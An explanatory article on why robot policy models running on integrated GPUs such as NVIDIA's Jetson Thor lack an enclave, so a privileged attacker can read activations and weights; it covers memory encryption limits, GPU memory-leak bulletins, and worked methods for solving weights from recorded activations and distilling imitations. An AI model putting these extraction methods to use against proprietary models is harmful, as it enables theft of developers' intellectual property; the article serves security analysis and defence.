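# Why a robot's AI model can be read while it runs: activations, integrated GPUs and the missing enclave

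## How a robot runs its own model, and what an enclave is

A growing number of robots run the AI model that controls them on an onboard computer. This model, called a policy or policy model, is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and instructions into motor commands. Its developer may have spent years training it, and then ships it inside a machine that somebody else owns. On the chips now commonly used in robots, whoever controls the operating system can copy the model from memory and read the numbers it computes while the robot works. Some server hardware defends against this with an enclave, a part of the computer that even the operating system cannot read. Current robot chips have no enclave around the GPU (graphics processing unit) that does the model's arithmetic.

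### One control step

One example is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a policy that Google DeepMind released to a small group of testers in July 2026. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists text, images and the robot's proprioception (its sense of its own joints, as numbers) as the inputs. The outputs are robot actions, also as numbers, which the model computes from the inputs by arithmetic.

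The model first converts the images and text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are fixed numbers learned in training, and adds up the products. If two incoming numbers are 3 and 1 and their weights are 0.5 and 2, the sum is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. The layer then applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The output of layer k is a(k) = f(W(k) × a(k−1)), where a(k−1) is the list from the previous layer, W(k) is the table of weights in layer k, and f is the simple function. Real policies have more elaborate layers, but most of their computation is still multiplication by weights.

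The lists a(1), a(2) and so on are the activations. They differ from the weights in how long they last. The weights define the model and stay the same from one step to the next, and they are identical in every robot that runs the same copy. The activations depend on what the cameras show at that moment, and the next step overwrites them. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large pre-trained models, place both inside one trust boundary, that of the model itself. (They call activations "hidden representations", a common synonym.)

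The last layer's output still has to be converted into movement. In the scheme that Gong and colleagues use, the policy produces an action, a control module converts it into movements that the robot's joints can carry out, and the hardware executes them. This changes the robot and its surroundings, so the next step begins with new images. Google DeepMind likewise recommends separate low-level controllers beneath its model for balance, force and collision-free motion. The policy therefore shares its computer with many other programs, including the middleware that carries messages between them, and each is a possible entry point for an attacker.

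### Why the model runs on the robot

A robot runs its model on board mainly to save time. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* puts the full cycle from perception to action at 250 milliseconds for the first version of the On-Device model, released in 2025. A gripper moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in that time, and exchanging data with a distant server would lengthen the delay. Connections also fail. Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many robotic applications have to work without network delay or without the internet at all, and Google DeepMind built On-Device 2 for those cases. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran its first Helix model entirely on low-power GPUs inside the robot, and Figure's *Helix* says this made the model ready for commercial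 use.

Some developers run the model off the robot instead. Gemini Robotics 2.5, a later Google DeepMind model, runs on cloud servers despite the delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Potts (2026), in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?*, reported that Microsoft Research found that moving the computation off the robot can improve task success. It also prevents anyone from reading the weights off the robot, because they were never stored there. But a robot that has to keep working when the network drops needs at least some policy on board, and that policy is exposed.

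### The chip: one memory for processor and GPU

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor is a family of computer modules for robots. Boston Dynamics, 1X, FANUC, Agile Robots and Amazon Robotics have all adopted the platform, according to Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules*. The specifications of the largest module, the T5000, come from Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*:

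| Part | Jetson T5000 |
|---|---|
| Processor | 14 Arm cores |
| GPU | 2,560 cores, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation |
| Memory | 128 GB, shared by processor and GPU |
| Memory speed | 273 GB per second |
| Power | 40 to 130 watts |

The processor runs ordinary programs and the operating system, which on Jetson is Linux. The GPU has many small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits the multiplications in a neural network. On Thor the GPU is integrated, which means it sits on the same chip as the processor and shares the same physical memory instead of having its own. This arrangement is called unified memory.

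NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model that can generate robot actions on Thor, has 4 billion parameters, according to Verdict. At two bytes each they fill 8 GB, and reading them once at 273 GB per second takes about 29 milliseconds. Thor can also work with four-bit weights, which reduces the total to 2 GB, but that is still far more than the chip's small, fast caches can hold. The chip therefore reads the weights from the shared memory again each time the model runs. It also writes activations too large for the caches to that memory and reads them back.

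CUDA is NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU software, and the company's *What's New in CUDA Toolkit 13.0 for Jetson Thor* explains that Thor's GPU can also work directly on memory that a program has obtained from the operating system in the ordinary way. In one example, a program maps a file into memory and the GPU counts the values in it, without copying the data or allocating memory specially for the GPU. Hardware keeps the processor's cached copies of the data consistent with the GPU's.

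A data-centre GPU is usually discrete, meaning it is a separate device with its own memory, connected to the processor by a link. The driver (the program that operates the GPU) copies the weights across the link, and the GPU then computes its activations and stores them in its own memory. The link is a natural place for hardware designers to encrypt traffic and block requests. An integrated GPU shares the processor's memory, so it has no such link. NVIDIA's term "unified virtual memory" can be confusing because in CUDA it means a single set of addresses, which on a discrete GPU may cover two separate memories. On Thor, the processor and GPU share one physical memory.

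### Who decides which memory a program can read

Because everything is in one memory, the kernel has to keep programs out of each other's data. The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs with more privilege than ordinary programs. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a page table, a list that the kernel keeps for each program. Each entry links a small block of virtual addresses (often 4 kilobytes) to a block of physical memory and records whether the program may read it or write to it. A program cannot reach a block that has no entry in its table.

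Devices need a similar check, because a GPU, a camera interface or a network card can read memory without going through the processor. An address-translation unit between the device and the memory limits the device to the blocks in the device's own table. Arm calls this unit a system memory management unit, and others call it an IOMMU. According to NVIDIA, the GPU on Thor can reach a program's ordinary memory through the processor's page tables.

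These checks are good at separating programs from each other and stopping a faulty device from overwriting the kernel. They don't protect against the kernel itself, because the kernel writes the tables. It can add an entry that points to the policy's weights and then read them like any other data.

Some systems place a hypervisor underneath the kernel. A hypervisor is a smaller program that runs one or more operating systems as guests, each in its own virtual machine. It keeps a second set of tables that the guests cannot change, and it can use them to block a guest's kernel from reading parts of memory. Whoever controls the hypervisor can still read all of the memory.

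NVIDIA also lets developers divide Thor's GPU into what Maheshwari calls isolated instances, using a feature named Multi-Instance GPU. This isolation mainly protects performance, so that an urgent task keeps its share of the GPU while slower work runs alongside it, and it does not keep the kernel out.

### What an enclave adds

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an execution environment that hardware isolates from the rest of the system, including the operating system. A full enclave provides three services.

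The first protection is isolation, which the hardware enforces by checking each attempt to access the enclave's memory. It blocks any attempt from outside the enclave, even when the kernel makes it and the kernel's page tables allow it. The kernel can still deny the enclave processor time or shut it down, so isolation keeps the enclave's contents secret but doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep working.

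A robot's main memory is on separate chips from its processor, and someone with the right equipment can tap the wires between them. The hardware therefore encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the processor chip and decrypts it when it returns, using a key that never leaves that chip. Stronger designs also detect changes to the stored data.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) it is running. A developer can use it to release model weights only to a genuine enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short number that changes if the software does. The developer's server sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, using a secret key tied to that chip. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and, if the fingerprint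 is the expected one, releases the key that decrypts the weights. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old signed reply. A robot that works offline has to complete this exchange before it loses its connection. A correct fingerprint only identifies the software, which may still contain bugs.

Confidential computing means keeping data isolated, and where necessary encrypted, while a computer processes it, and proving to outsiders that this is being done. NVIDIA offers it on some data-centre GPUs but not on Jetson.

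Chips with Arm processors, including Thor, have an older and narrower mechanism called TrustZone, which divides the chip into a secure world and a normal world. Every memory request carries a mark showing which world it came from, and hardware filters reject requests from the normal world for memory that belongs to the secure one. The robot's Linux system, GPU driver and policy all run in the normal world. A small separate operating system runs in the secure world and typically guards cryptographic keys, so taking over Linux does not by itself give an intruder the keys. TrustZone provides only isolation, and a chip maker that wants memory encryption or attestation has to add them.

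Each of these designs has a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a policy that runs as an ordinary Linux program, the base includes the chip, its firmware, the kernel with all its drivers, and every program with administrator rights. An enclave reduces this to the chip, some firmware and the code inside the enclave. A component belongs to the base because its failure would break the protection, so "trusted" doesn't mean that it is well written.

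### Three attackers

How much these protections help depends on what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker is another program running on the robot with ordinary rights. It might be a mapping tool the owner installed, or a package someone tampered with before it reached the robot. Gong and colleagues cite a trojanised version of SROS2, a set of security tools for the widely used robot middleware ROS 2. The kernel's page tables prevent such a program from reading the policy's memory unless it exploits a flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver, or the policy's code shares that memory carelessly.

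A privileged attacker controls the operating system kernel but does not touch the hardware. The attacker may be a remote intruder who exploited a bug, someone who got a malicious update past the robot's checks, or the robot's lawful owner, who on many machines needs only the administrator password. This attacker controls the page tables, so only a protection that the kernel cannot change, such as an enclave or a hypervisor outside the kernel's control, can keep the attacker from reading the model.

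A physical attacker has the robot in hand and can probe, disturb or open it. Such an attacker might find debugging features on the board. On NVIDIA's developer kit for Thor, for example, Maheshwari lists a JTAG connector (a standard port for inspecting a chip from outside), a USB port reserved for debugging, and a button that forces the board into recovery mode. Engineers use these for convenience, and a robot maker that designs its own board around the module can leave them off. The wires to the memory chips are harder to remove. Memory encryption makes tapping them much less useful, but it does little against an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply at the right instant so that the processor skips a security check.

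## Why activations can be read on current integrated GPUs

A privileged attacker doesn't need a flaw in the GPU to read a policy's activations, because the activations are in the robot's main memory and the kernel controls access to it. The details depend on where the activations are at a given moment, so this section follows one tensor (a block of numbers arranged in rows and columns) from the time the driver reserves memory for it until other data replaces it.

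Suppose a policy has 3 billion weights and receives images from three cameras. It turns each image into 256 tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers that represents one patch of the image. One layer's output is then a tensor with 768 rows and 2,048 columns. At two bytes per number, it fills 768 × 2,048 × 2 = 3,145,728 bytes, or exactly 3 MiB (a mebibyte is 1,048,576 bytes). The weights fill 6 GB, about 1,900 times as much.

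One row of the tensor takes 4,096 bytes, which is also a common size for the blocks of memory that a page table maps. If the software stores the tensor row by row from the start of a block, one new page-table entry exposes the layer's full output for one image patch, and 768 entries expose the whole tensor.

### From allocation to reuse

The policy runs inside an ordinary Linux program, which asks the GPU driver for memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra*, a programming guide for the family of chips that Jetson modules use, recommends "device memory" for buffers used only in the intermediate steps of a GPU computation. Activations fit that description. On a Tegra chip, device memory comes from the same shared memory as everything else.

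The guide lists device memory as "not directly accessible" to the processor, probably because the driver gives the program no processor address for the buffer rather than because the hardware blocks access, so the program has to ask the GPU to copy the values out before its ordinary code can use them. The driver's kernel component keeps track of the physical blocks, and the kernel can map them for the processor at any time. On Thor even the copy is optional, because the GPU can also write its results to ordinary program memory.

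Who can read the tensor after that depends on where it is:

| Where the tensor is | The policy's own program | Other programs | The kernel | Other devices on the chip | A probe on the memory lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the GPU, during the computation | Yes, with GPU code | Only if the GPU leaves data behind | Yes, by making the GPU write it out | No | No |
| In main memory, until a later result overwrites it | Yes | No | Yes | If the kernel gives them access | Encrypted data only |
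| In memory that the program has released | No | Only if the driver hands it over uncleared | Yes, until something clears it | If the kernel gives them access | Encrypted data only |

The GPU computes the layer in small pieces. It keeps running sums in registers, tiny stores next to the arithmetic units, and the pieces it is working on in local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU. The finished values pass through a cache to main memory. NVIDIA describes cache coherence on Jetson chips before Thor as one-way: the GPU can read the newest values in the processor's caches, but the processor can't read the newest values in the GPU's. A kernel that reads main memory too soon may therefore get old numbers. It can wait, or it can use the driver to flush the GPU's cache or copy the tensor somewhere else. On Thor, an attacker can skip this step when the program uses ordinary memory.

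The tensor doesn't last long in main memory. Inference software usually reserves a pool of memory once and reuses it from layer to layer, so a later result may overwrite the tensor within milliseconds. An attacker who wants every layer's output must copy each tensor before that happens or slow the program down, which the kernel can do because it decides when programs run. In practice, it is easier for someone with administrator rights to attach a debugger to the policy's program, or replace one of its libraries with a version that saves each layer's output to disk.

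The kernel controls which memory other devices on the chip, such as the video encoder or the network interface, can access. Each request from a device carries a label, which the address-translation unit uses to find that device's table. NVIDIA added a way for programs on Thor to export a GPU buffer as a "dmabuf", a standard Linux handle that lets other devices' drivers use the same memory without copying it. This is useful for sharing camera frames. A policy doesn't need to export its activations, but an attacker who controls the kernel can still add an entry to the network interface's table that gives it access to them.

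The kernel's settings can also determine whether the translation unit restricts devices at all. In *Disable Jetson AGX Orin IOMMU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer described turning the unit off for devices on the PCIe expansion bus of an Orin, the Jetson generation before Thor. The developer changed one kernel option and deleted a few lines from the file that describes the hardware to the kernel. Anyone who can install a kernel can do the same, unless secure boot rejects the altered version.

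A program without administrator rights needs to exploit a bug to get this far. Ubuntu's May security notice, *USN-8296-2* (2026), announced fixes to many components of the Linux kernel for Tegra chips, including the GPU drivers, the Bluetooth drivers and the code that manages direct memory transfers. Ubuntu warned that an attacker could possibly use the flaws to compromise the system. Robots often run for years on the software they shipped with, so a published fix may take a long time to reach them.

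In the last step, the policy's program exits or frees memory, and the driver returns the blocks to a shared pool and later assigns them to another program. The driver should clear the blocks before reassigning them, but AMD's Linux drivers did not always do so, according to *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, a security bulletin AMD first published in February 2025. A program with ordinary privileges could therefore read data that an earlier program had left in the main memory of the same GPU. The affected products include several series of Ryzen Embedded processors, which AMD sells for industrial machines. AMD fixed the flaw in Linux 6.10, and for the embedded chips it points customers to version 6.12.25.

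### What Jetson's memory encryption does

Jetson's memory encryption does not protect against all of these readers. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* describes 128-bit AES-XTS encryption, a standard method for stored data, on both Orin and Thor, and NVIDIA turns it on by default. The memory controller, a circuit between the chip's components and the memory chips, encrypts data when it is written to memory and decrypts it when it is read. On Orin, the lowest-level bootloader sets this up long before Linux starts. NVIDIA first shipped the feature in January 2023 and expects it to have little or no effect on memory performance.

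NVIDIA says the memory encryption is meant to protect against "hardware snooping attacks". Someone who taps the wires to the memory chips records encrypted data. But the memory controller decrypts the data before passing it to the component that requested it. The GPU therefore receives activations as the plain numbers it needs for multiplication, and the processor receives the same numbers when it requests them on behalf of the kernel. Neither needs a key. The encryption makes memory access slightly slower but otherwise changes nothing for software, including an attacker's.

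On Orin, NVIDIA implements the encryption with a carve-out, a region of memory that the memory controller reserves for particular users. Registers in the controller determine which of the chip's components can reach the region, and NVIDIA's *SDRAM Configuration* lists the corresponding fields in the boot configuration. The carve-out used for encryption covers all of Orin's memory, so the processor must be able to reach it for Linux to run. A GPU enclave would need a smaller carve-out that the processor's ordinary software cannot reach.

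NVIDIA's page on memory encryption mentions neither integrity protection, which detects altered data, nor replay protection, which detects when someone has put back an older copy that was once valid. AES-XTS provides neither on its own. It encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight of the tensor's numbers, and its output is also 16 bytes, which leaves no room for a checksum. If someone flips one stored bit, eight activations decrypt to garbage and the GPU keeps computing with them. If someone writes an old encrypted block back to the same address, it decrypts correctly to the old values.

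The method also leaks a little information. It mixes the address into the calculation, so equal values at different addresses look different on the wires. But equal values at the same address look the same until the key changes, so a probe can detect that a block hasn't changed since the last control step, though not what it contains. NVIDIA may have added further checks it doesn't describe, but a robot maker shouldn't count on them.

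### Why the secure world cannot hold the policy

Both chips already have a limited enclave in TrustZone's secure world, which runs an open-source operating system called OP-TEE. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* documents it for the Orin and Thor modules. OP-TEE runs trusted applications, small programs that serve programs in Linux. A Linux program sends a request and data through shared memory, and the trusted application processes them hidden from Linux and returns an answer. NVIDIA's *Trusted Application and Client Application Development* explains that OP-TEE verifies a trusted application's signature before loading it from the ordinary file system, so an intruder in Linux can't simply substitute another one.

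This suits a program that stores a key and signs things with it, but a policy is far larger. The secure world on Thor has 80 MB of memory by default, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?*. The weights in the example take up 75 times as much. Even compressed to four bits each, they would fill 1.5 GB, almost 19 times the default. The 3 MiB tensor would fit easily, so a scheme that moves only a few operations into the secure world has fewer problems with space.

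The memory limit is the easier problem to fix, because the 80 MB figure comes from a boot configuration file that a robot maker can presumably change. The arithmetic is harder, because a trusted application runs on the processor, whose few cores are too slow for it. If the policy uses each weight once per token, one pass over 768 tokens takes 2 × 3 billion × 768, or about 4.6 trillion, multiplications and additions.

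It is less clear whether code in the secure world could use the GPU. NVIDIA's guides to OP-TEE don't mention a GPU driver, but they do describe pseudo trusted applications, which run as part of the secure operating system and can give other trusted applications access to hardware drivers. A GPU driver could go there, but someone would have to write or port one, decide how Linux and the secure world take turns on the GPU, and make sure that neither can read data the other left on it. It is also unconfirmed whether Thor's GPU can reach the secure world's memory.

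OP-TEE can still hold the key to an encrypted model file and decrypt the file when the robot starts, which protects the copy on a stolen disk. But the GPU's driver runs in Linux, so the decrypted weights have to go into memory that Linux manages, and the activations go there too when the policy runs.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing stops at discrete GPUs

Thor's GPU belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Blackwell data-centre GPUs. But when a developer asked how to enable confidential computing and TDISP on Thor in another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, the reply was that Thor doesn't seem to support either feature and that "they're for dGPU only", meaning discrete GPUs.

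TDISP stands for TEE Device Interface Security Protocol. It lets an enclave on the processor check a separate device, such as a discrete GPU, and then attach it, so that the two can exchange data without exposing it to the operating system. The developer mistook it for a "trusted display" feature that encrypts the picture on its way to a screen. With the correct meaning, the reply makes sense, because the protocol is for devices on the PCIe bus and Thor's built-in GPU already shares the processor's memory.

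There is a firmer answer for a similar chip, the GB10 in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, which also combines Arm processor cores and a Blackwell GPU that share one memory. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the reply says that the machine doesn't support confidential computing. When asked whether this applied to all chips that combine NVIDIA's Grace processor with a Blackwell GPU, including the large GB200, the respondent said it was specific to the GB10. The GPU's generation therefore isn't enough to tell whether a chip supports confidential computing.

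NVIDIA's release notes for version 580 of its trusted computing software are consistent with the forum reply. They list four supported features: two for Hopper GPUs (the generation before Blackwell), one for Blackwell GPUs and one for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. None is for a Jetson module. A formal statement about Thor would be better evidence than a forum reply and a list that leaves it out.

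Thor's processor may be closer to having a modern enclave than its GPU is. In *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*, a developer on Arm's forum pointed out that Thor's processor cores support CCA, Arm's newer enclave architecture. According to the Arm manual the developer cited, the cores use the extension behind CCA only if a particular input signal is low. The developer asked how to set that signal on Thor, and it isn't clear whether NVIDIA lets customers do so. Even if it does, protecting programs on the processor doesn't automatically protect the work they give to the GPU.

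### Other makers' chips, and data left between programs

Arm's Mali GPUs, Qualcomm's and Apple's GPUs, and the integrated graphics of AMD and Intel also share main memory with the processor. The kernel can read the GPU's data on such a chip unless a filter outside its control blocks it, so activations are most likely exposed on these GPUs too. This is an inference from the shared memory, though, and a maker may have added such a filter for a narrow purpose like copy-protected video. There is much better evidence on whether a weaker attacker, an ordinary program, can read another program's data.

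Most of that evidence comes from *LeftoverLocals* (2024), in which the security company Trail of Bits found that some GPUs did not clear their local memory between programs. In the test, one program repeatedly filled local memory with a marker value, such as 123. A second program copied out whatever local memory contained before writing anything there, which can take under ten lines of GPU code. If the marker turned up in the copy, the GPU leaked. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers and saw leaks on those from three. The reading program needed only permission to use the GPU, which most operating systems give to any application.

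They then used the leak to listen in on a chatbot running on a large discrete AMD card, which leaked about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of work and about 181 MB per question. Over the model's 33 layers, the listener collected around 80 MB of weights, enough to identify which public model was running and download a complete copy. The input to the last layer, about 4 KB of activations, fitted entirely in local memory. The listener captured this input and multiplied it by the downloaded weights to recover the chatbot's words with few errors.

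Trail of Bits replaced one multiplication routine in the chatbot's software because the original didn't store its data conveniently for the attack. The new routine was written in what the researchers considered the more usual style for GPUs. The method also relies on a public copy of the weights, which doesn't exist for a proprietary policy. But the leak itself required neither the new routine nor public weights, and it exposed activations to a program with no special rights.

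The makers' positions differed at the time and have changed since. The table combines what Trail of Bits reported with AMD's later bulletins:

| Maker | Position in January 2024 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Not affected, by its own account | None needed |
| Arm | Not affected, by its own account | None needed |
| Intel | No leak found in testing; no reply from Intel | None needed on that evidence |
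| Apple | Leak on some devices, including a MacBook Air with an M2 chip | In the A17 and M3 chips; one older iPad also appeared patched |
| Qualcomm | Leak on some devices | Firmware version 2.07, for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in Trail of Bits' tests, but Google confirmed one on some GPUs | Driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| AMD | Leak | An optional operating mode, from May 2024 |

Trail of Bits notes that earlier academic work had found leaks between programs on NVIDIA GPUs, including from local memory, and suggests that the company therefore knew about the problem. This may partly explain NVIDIA's clean result.

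AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a fix: a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears the registers between programs. An administrator has to turn it on, and AMD expects it to slow down systems on which several programs would otherwise share the GPU, which could include robots. The affected products range from data-centre cards to processors with integrated graphics, including the recent Ryzen AI Max 300 series. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers a related flaw in the GPU's registers, and the mode that fixes it is also off by default.

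AMD's protective mode would be a particular problem for robots. NVIDIA's example of a robot's workload is mapping, object detection and motion planning, all running on the GPU at the same time. For small jobs like these, CUDA on Thor has a service that combines work from several programs to keep the GPU busy. With AMD's mode on, the three programs would have to take turns, and the robot maker would have to check that each still met its deadline.

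In May, AMD (2026) disclosed two more flaws of this kind. In the first, GPU firmware had not properly cleaned up shared registers, so an administrator in one virtual machine might reach data from another. The second, more serious flaw was in the hardware that handles JPEG images. A malicious program could get into the part of that hardware assigned to another program and potentially read and write that program's data. Most of the affected products were data-centre accelerators, but the JPEG flaw also affected the MI300A, on which the processor and GPU share one memory. AMD had already released fixes for both flaws.

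Fixes of this kind protect programs or virtual machines from one another. On a robot, the driver that clears the memory runs in the kernel, so a privileged attacker can turn off the clearing or read the activations before the driver erases them.

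## What someone who reads the activations gains

On today's Jetson robots, a privileged attacker who wants to copy the policy has little use for activations, because the kernel can read the weights from the same memory. Anyone who has the weights and the program that uses them can run the policy on another machine and compute any activation there.

This objection is correct as long as nothing hides the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a kind of protection scheme that does hide them, in which an enclave gives the GPU only a disguised version. A weaker attacker may read only fragments of GPU memory, as the listening program in Trail of Bits' test did. Sometimes the secret is what the robot perceives, since a robot in a home or a hospital films the people around it and its activations carry information about those images. The kernel can usually read the camera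 images too, so reading the activations reveals more mainly when the images are better protected than the activations, or when the robot saves activations in a log or sends them to a server.

Defensive research has leaned towards protecting the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices. Half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

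### Solving for the weights

Much of a policy's computation is linear steps, y = Wx + b. The list of numbers entering the step is x, W is the table of weights, b is a list of fixed offsets (left out of the earlier formula), and y is the result before the layer applies its function f. If someone records x and y, the only unknowns are W and b, which stay the same every time the step runs.

Take a step with two inputs and one output, so that y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose the attacker records three pairs:

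- inputs 1 and 1 give 3.5
- inputs 3 and 1 give 4.5
- inputs 1 and 2 give 5.5

Between the first pair and the second, x₁ rises by 2 and y rises by 1, so w₁ is 0.5. Between the first and the third, x₂ rises by 1 and y rises by 2, so w₂ is 2. Putting both weights into the first equation gives b = 3.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 1, so three pairs are enough to find the three unknowns.

Each output of a step with 2,048 inputs depends on 2,048 weights and one offset, so the attacker needs at least 2,049 input-output pairs to find them. More outputs don't raise that number, because each pair gives one equation for every output. With 2,048 outputs, the same 2,049 pairs determine about 4.2 million weights and offsets. To calculate them, the attacker writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix X, adds a 1 at the bottom of each column to account for the offsets b, and writes the outputs as the columns of a matrix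 Y. The weights W and offsets b are then [W b] = YX⁻¹. The inverse X⁻¹ exists only if the columns of X are independent, meaning that no column is a sum of multiples of the others.

The example policy processes 768 tokens in each control step and applies the same W to every token, so each step yields 768 pairs. Recording enough pairs takes three steps (2,304 pairs), or less than a second at four steps per second. The recording would fill 18 MiB, though, while W fills only 8 MiB, so an attacker who can read W would copy it instead.

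### Why real recovery takes longer

Three steps are enough only if the pairs are independent, and a robot's camera produces very repetitive data. If the robot stands still, the second frame is almost the same as the first, and its 768 pairs add almost no new information. Within a frame, many patches show the same wall or table top. Activations also tend to be correlated, so when one number in the list is large, certain others usually are too. The 2,304 columns may then vary strongly in a few hundred directions and hardly at all in the rest. The equations barely constrain how W acts in those weak directions.

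Rounding makes this worse. Bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, rounds each value by up to about 0.4%. The condition number of X measures how much the equations can magnify such an error. With a condition number of 1,000, an error of 0.4% can grow to 400%, making the recovered weights useless. The usual remedy is to collect many more pairs than necessary and choose the W and b that best fit all of them, so that the rounding errors partly cancel out.

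Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, did this for two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They got the activations from a cryptographic protocol, not from GPU memory. In this protocol, a server keeps the weights secret but gives a client the activations in shuffled order, so that the client can compute the nonlinear functions, which are slow to compute under encryption. The researchers acted as a dishonest client and repeatedly sent the same prompt. Small random rounding errors in the protocol made each set of activations slightly different. The sets were similar enough for the researchers to undo the differences in shuffling, but this similarity also gave the equations a very high condition number, so they sent 16 times as many queries as the widest layer has inputs: 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about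 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated the cost at under a dollar for each model.

The copies were close but worked noticeably worse at first. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 31.8 to 44.5 for Pythia-70m and from 21.1 to 47.9 for GPT-2. At most six minutes of further training brought both copies to within 2% of the originals.

Reading a robot's memory would be easier in some ways than attacking the protocol. The activations are in their true order, and the robot's owner can show the cameras thousands of different scenes. But the robot's two-byte numbers are much less precise than the protocol's, and a policy with 3 billion weights is about 40 times the size of Pythia-70m. Li and colleagues warn that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow. With their margin of 16, the example layer would require 43 control steps, or about 11 seconds. Even a hundred times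 as many steps would take only 18 minutes, so the variety and precision of the data are probably bigger obstacles than time.

If the GPU writes y to memory before applying f, the attacker can ignore f. If only f(y) reaches memory, and f replaces negative values with zero, a positive result still gives an exact equation, but from a zero the attacker learns only that the sum was zero or less. If half the results are zero, the attacker needs about twice as many pairs. The attacker must also use a separate set of equations for each output, because different pairs give positive results for different outputs.

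GPU software often combines several operations and writes only the last result to memory. The attacker may then see only the input and output of a whole block. The block contains several tables of weights with nonlinear functions, so no set of linear equations connects its input to its output. A block may also contain attention, which makes each token's output depend on other tokens' inputs, so 768 tokens no longer give 768 separate input-output pairs. The attacker then has to train a replacement for the block or use more specialised methods.

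Missing part of a tensor is worse for the attacker than copying some unrelated memory along with it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) analyzes equations with parts missing or added. When some inputs are missing, the solution includes their effect in the weights of the remaining inputs. For example, if a visible input has a weight of 0.5, and a missing input with a weight of 2 always has the same value as the visible one, the solution gives the visible input a weight of 2.5. If the attacker includes values that don't belong to the layer, an exact solution gives them weights of zero, as long as there are enough pairs and the extra values are independent of the real inputs.

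### Training an imitation

An attacker can also copy what a policy does without recovering its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that companies use this to make smaller, cheaper models, and that competitors can use it to copy a model without permission. To copy a robot's policy this way, an attacker records the camera images and the resulting motor commands, then trains a new network on them.

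The commands contain few numbers. If a policy outputs the next 50 positions for each of eight motors, the thief gets 400 numbers per control step. One layer's activations in the example contain about 1.6 million. Many of them are redundant, but together they show how the teacher represented the scene on the way to its answer. The student can learn to match this representation as well as the commands. A typical training objective is to minimise

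‖s − t‖² + λ‖P(hₛ) − hₜ‖²

where s and t are the student's and the teacher's commands, hₛ and hₜ are their activations at some layer, and λ sets how much the activations count. P converts the student's activations to the teacher's format, because the two networks may differ in size. *RT-VLA* (2026) uses such a conversion for a student with a different image encoder: it changes the length of the student's lists and the number of the teacher's tokens until they fit. *W2A* (2026) goes further and trains a robot's action model on the internal representations of a video model, so the teacher doesn't even have to be a policy.

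In one study, training a smaller model on the original's activations as well as its outputs improved it slightly. *Shallow-π* (Jeon, Choi and Kim, 2026) shortened a policy called π0.5 from 18 layers to 6 and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. When trained only on recorded demonstrations, the shortened model succeeded 93.0% of the time. Adding the original model's outputs raised this to 93.9%. Adding its attention pattern at one middle layer (how strongly each planned action draws on each part of the images and the instruction) raised it to 94.6%. More internal data wasn't always better. When the shortened model had to match the attention of all tokens, not only those for actions, success fell to 61.5%, and the 4-layer and 9-layer versions failed completely.

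These gains are small, but Jeon and colleagues built the student from the teacher's own layers and had the original demonstrations. A thief would start with less, and one who had neither might learn more from the activations. *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a larger effect on one group of LIBERO tasks. A policy trained on actions alone succeeded 81.6% of the time, while versions that also matched a teacher's internal features or attention reached 94.8% to 98.0%. That teacher supplied knowledge of three-dimensional geometry and was not the policy being copied, so the difference doesn't estimate a thief's gain. It does suggest that a policy can learn some things from internal representations that it learns slowly from actions.

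*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) gives two reasons why copying a policy from its behaviour may not be worthwhile. First, developers train valuable policies on large amounts of varied data, sometimes from many kinds of robot, and a thief with one or a few robots can't easily collect enough to match it. Second, the imitation often performs worse than the original. Activations may help with the second problem, because each recording gives the imitation more to learn from. The first problem remains, since the attacker still gets activations only for the scenes the policy processes.

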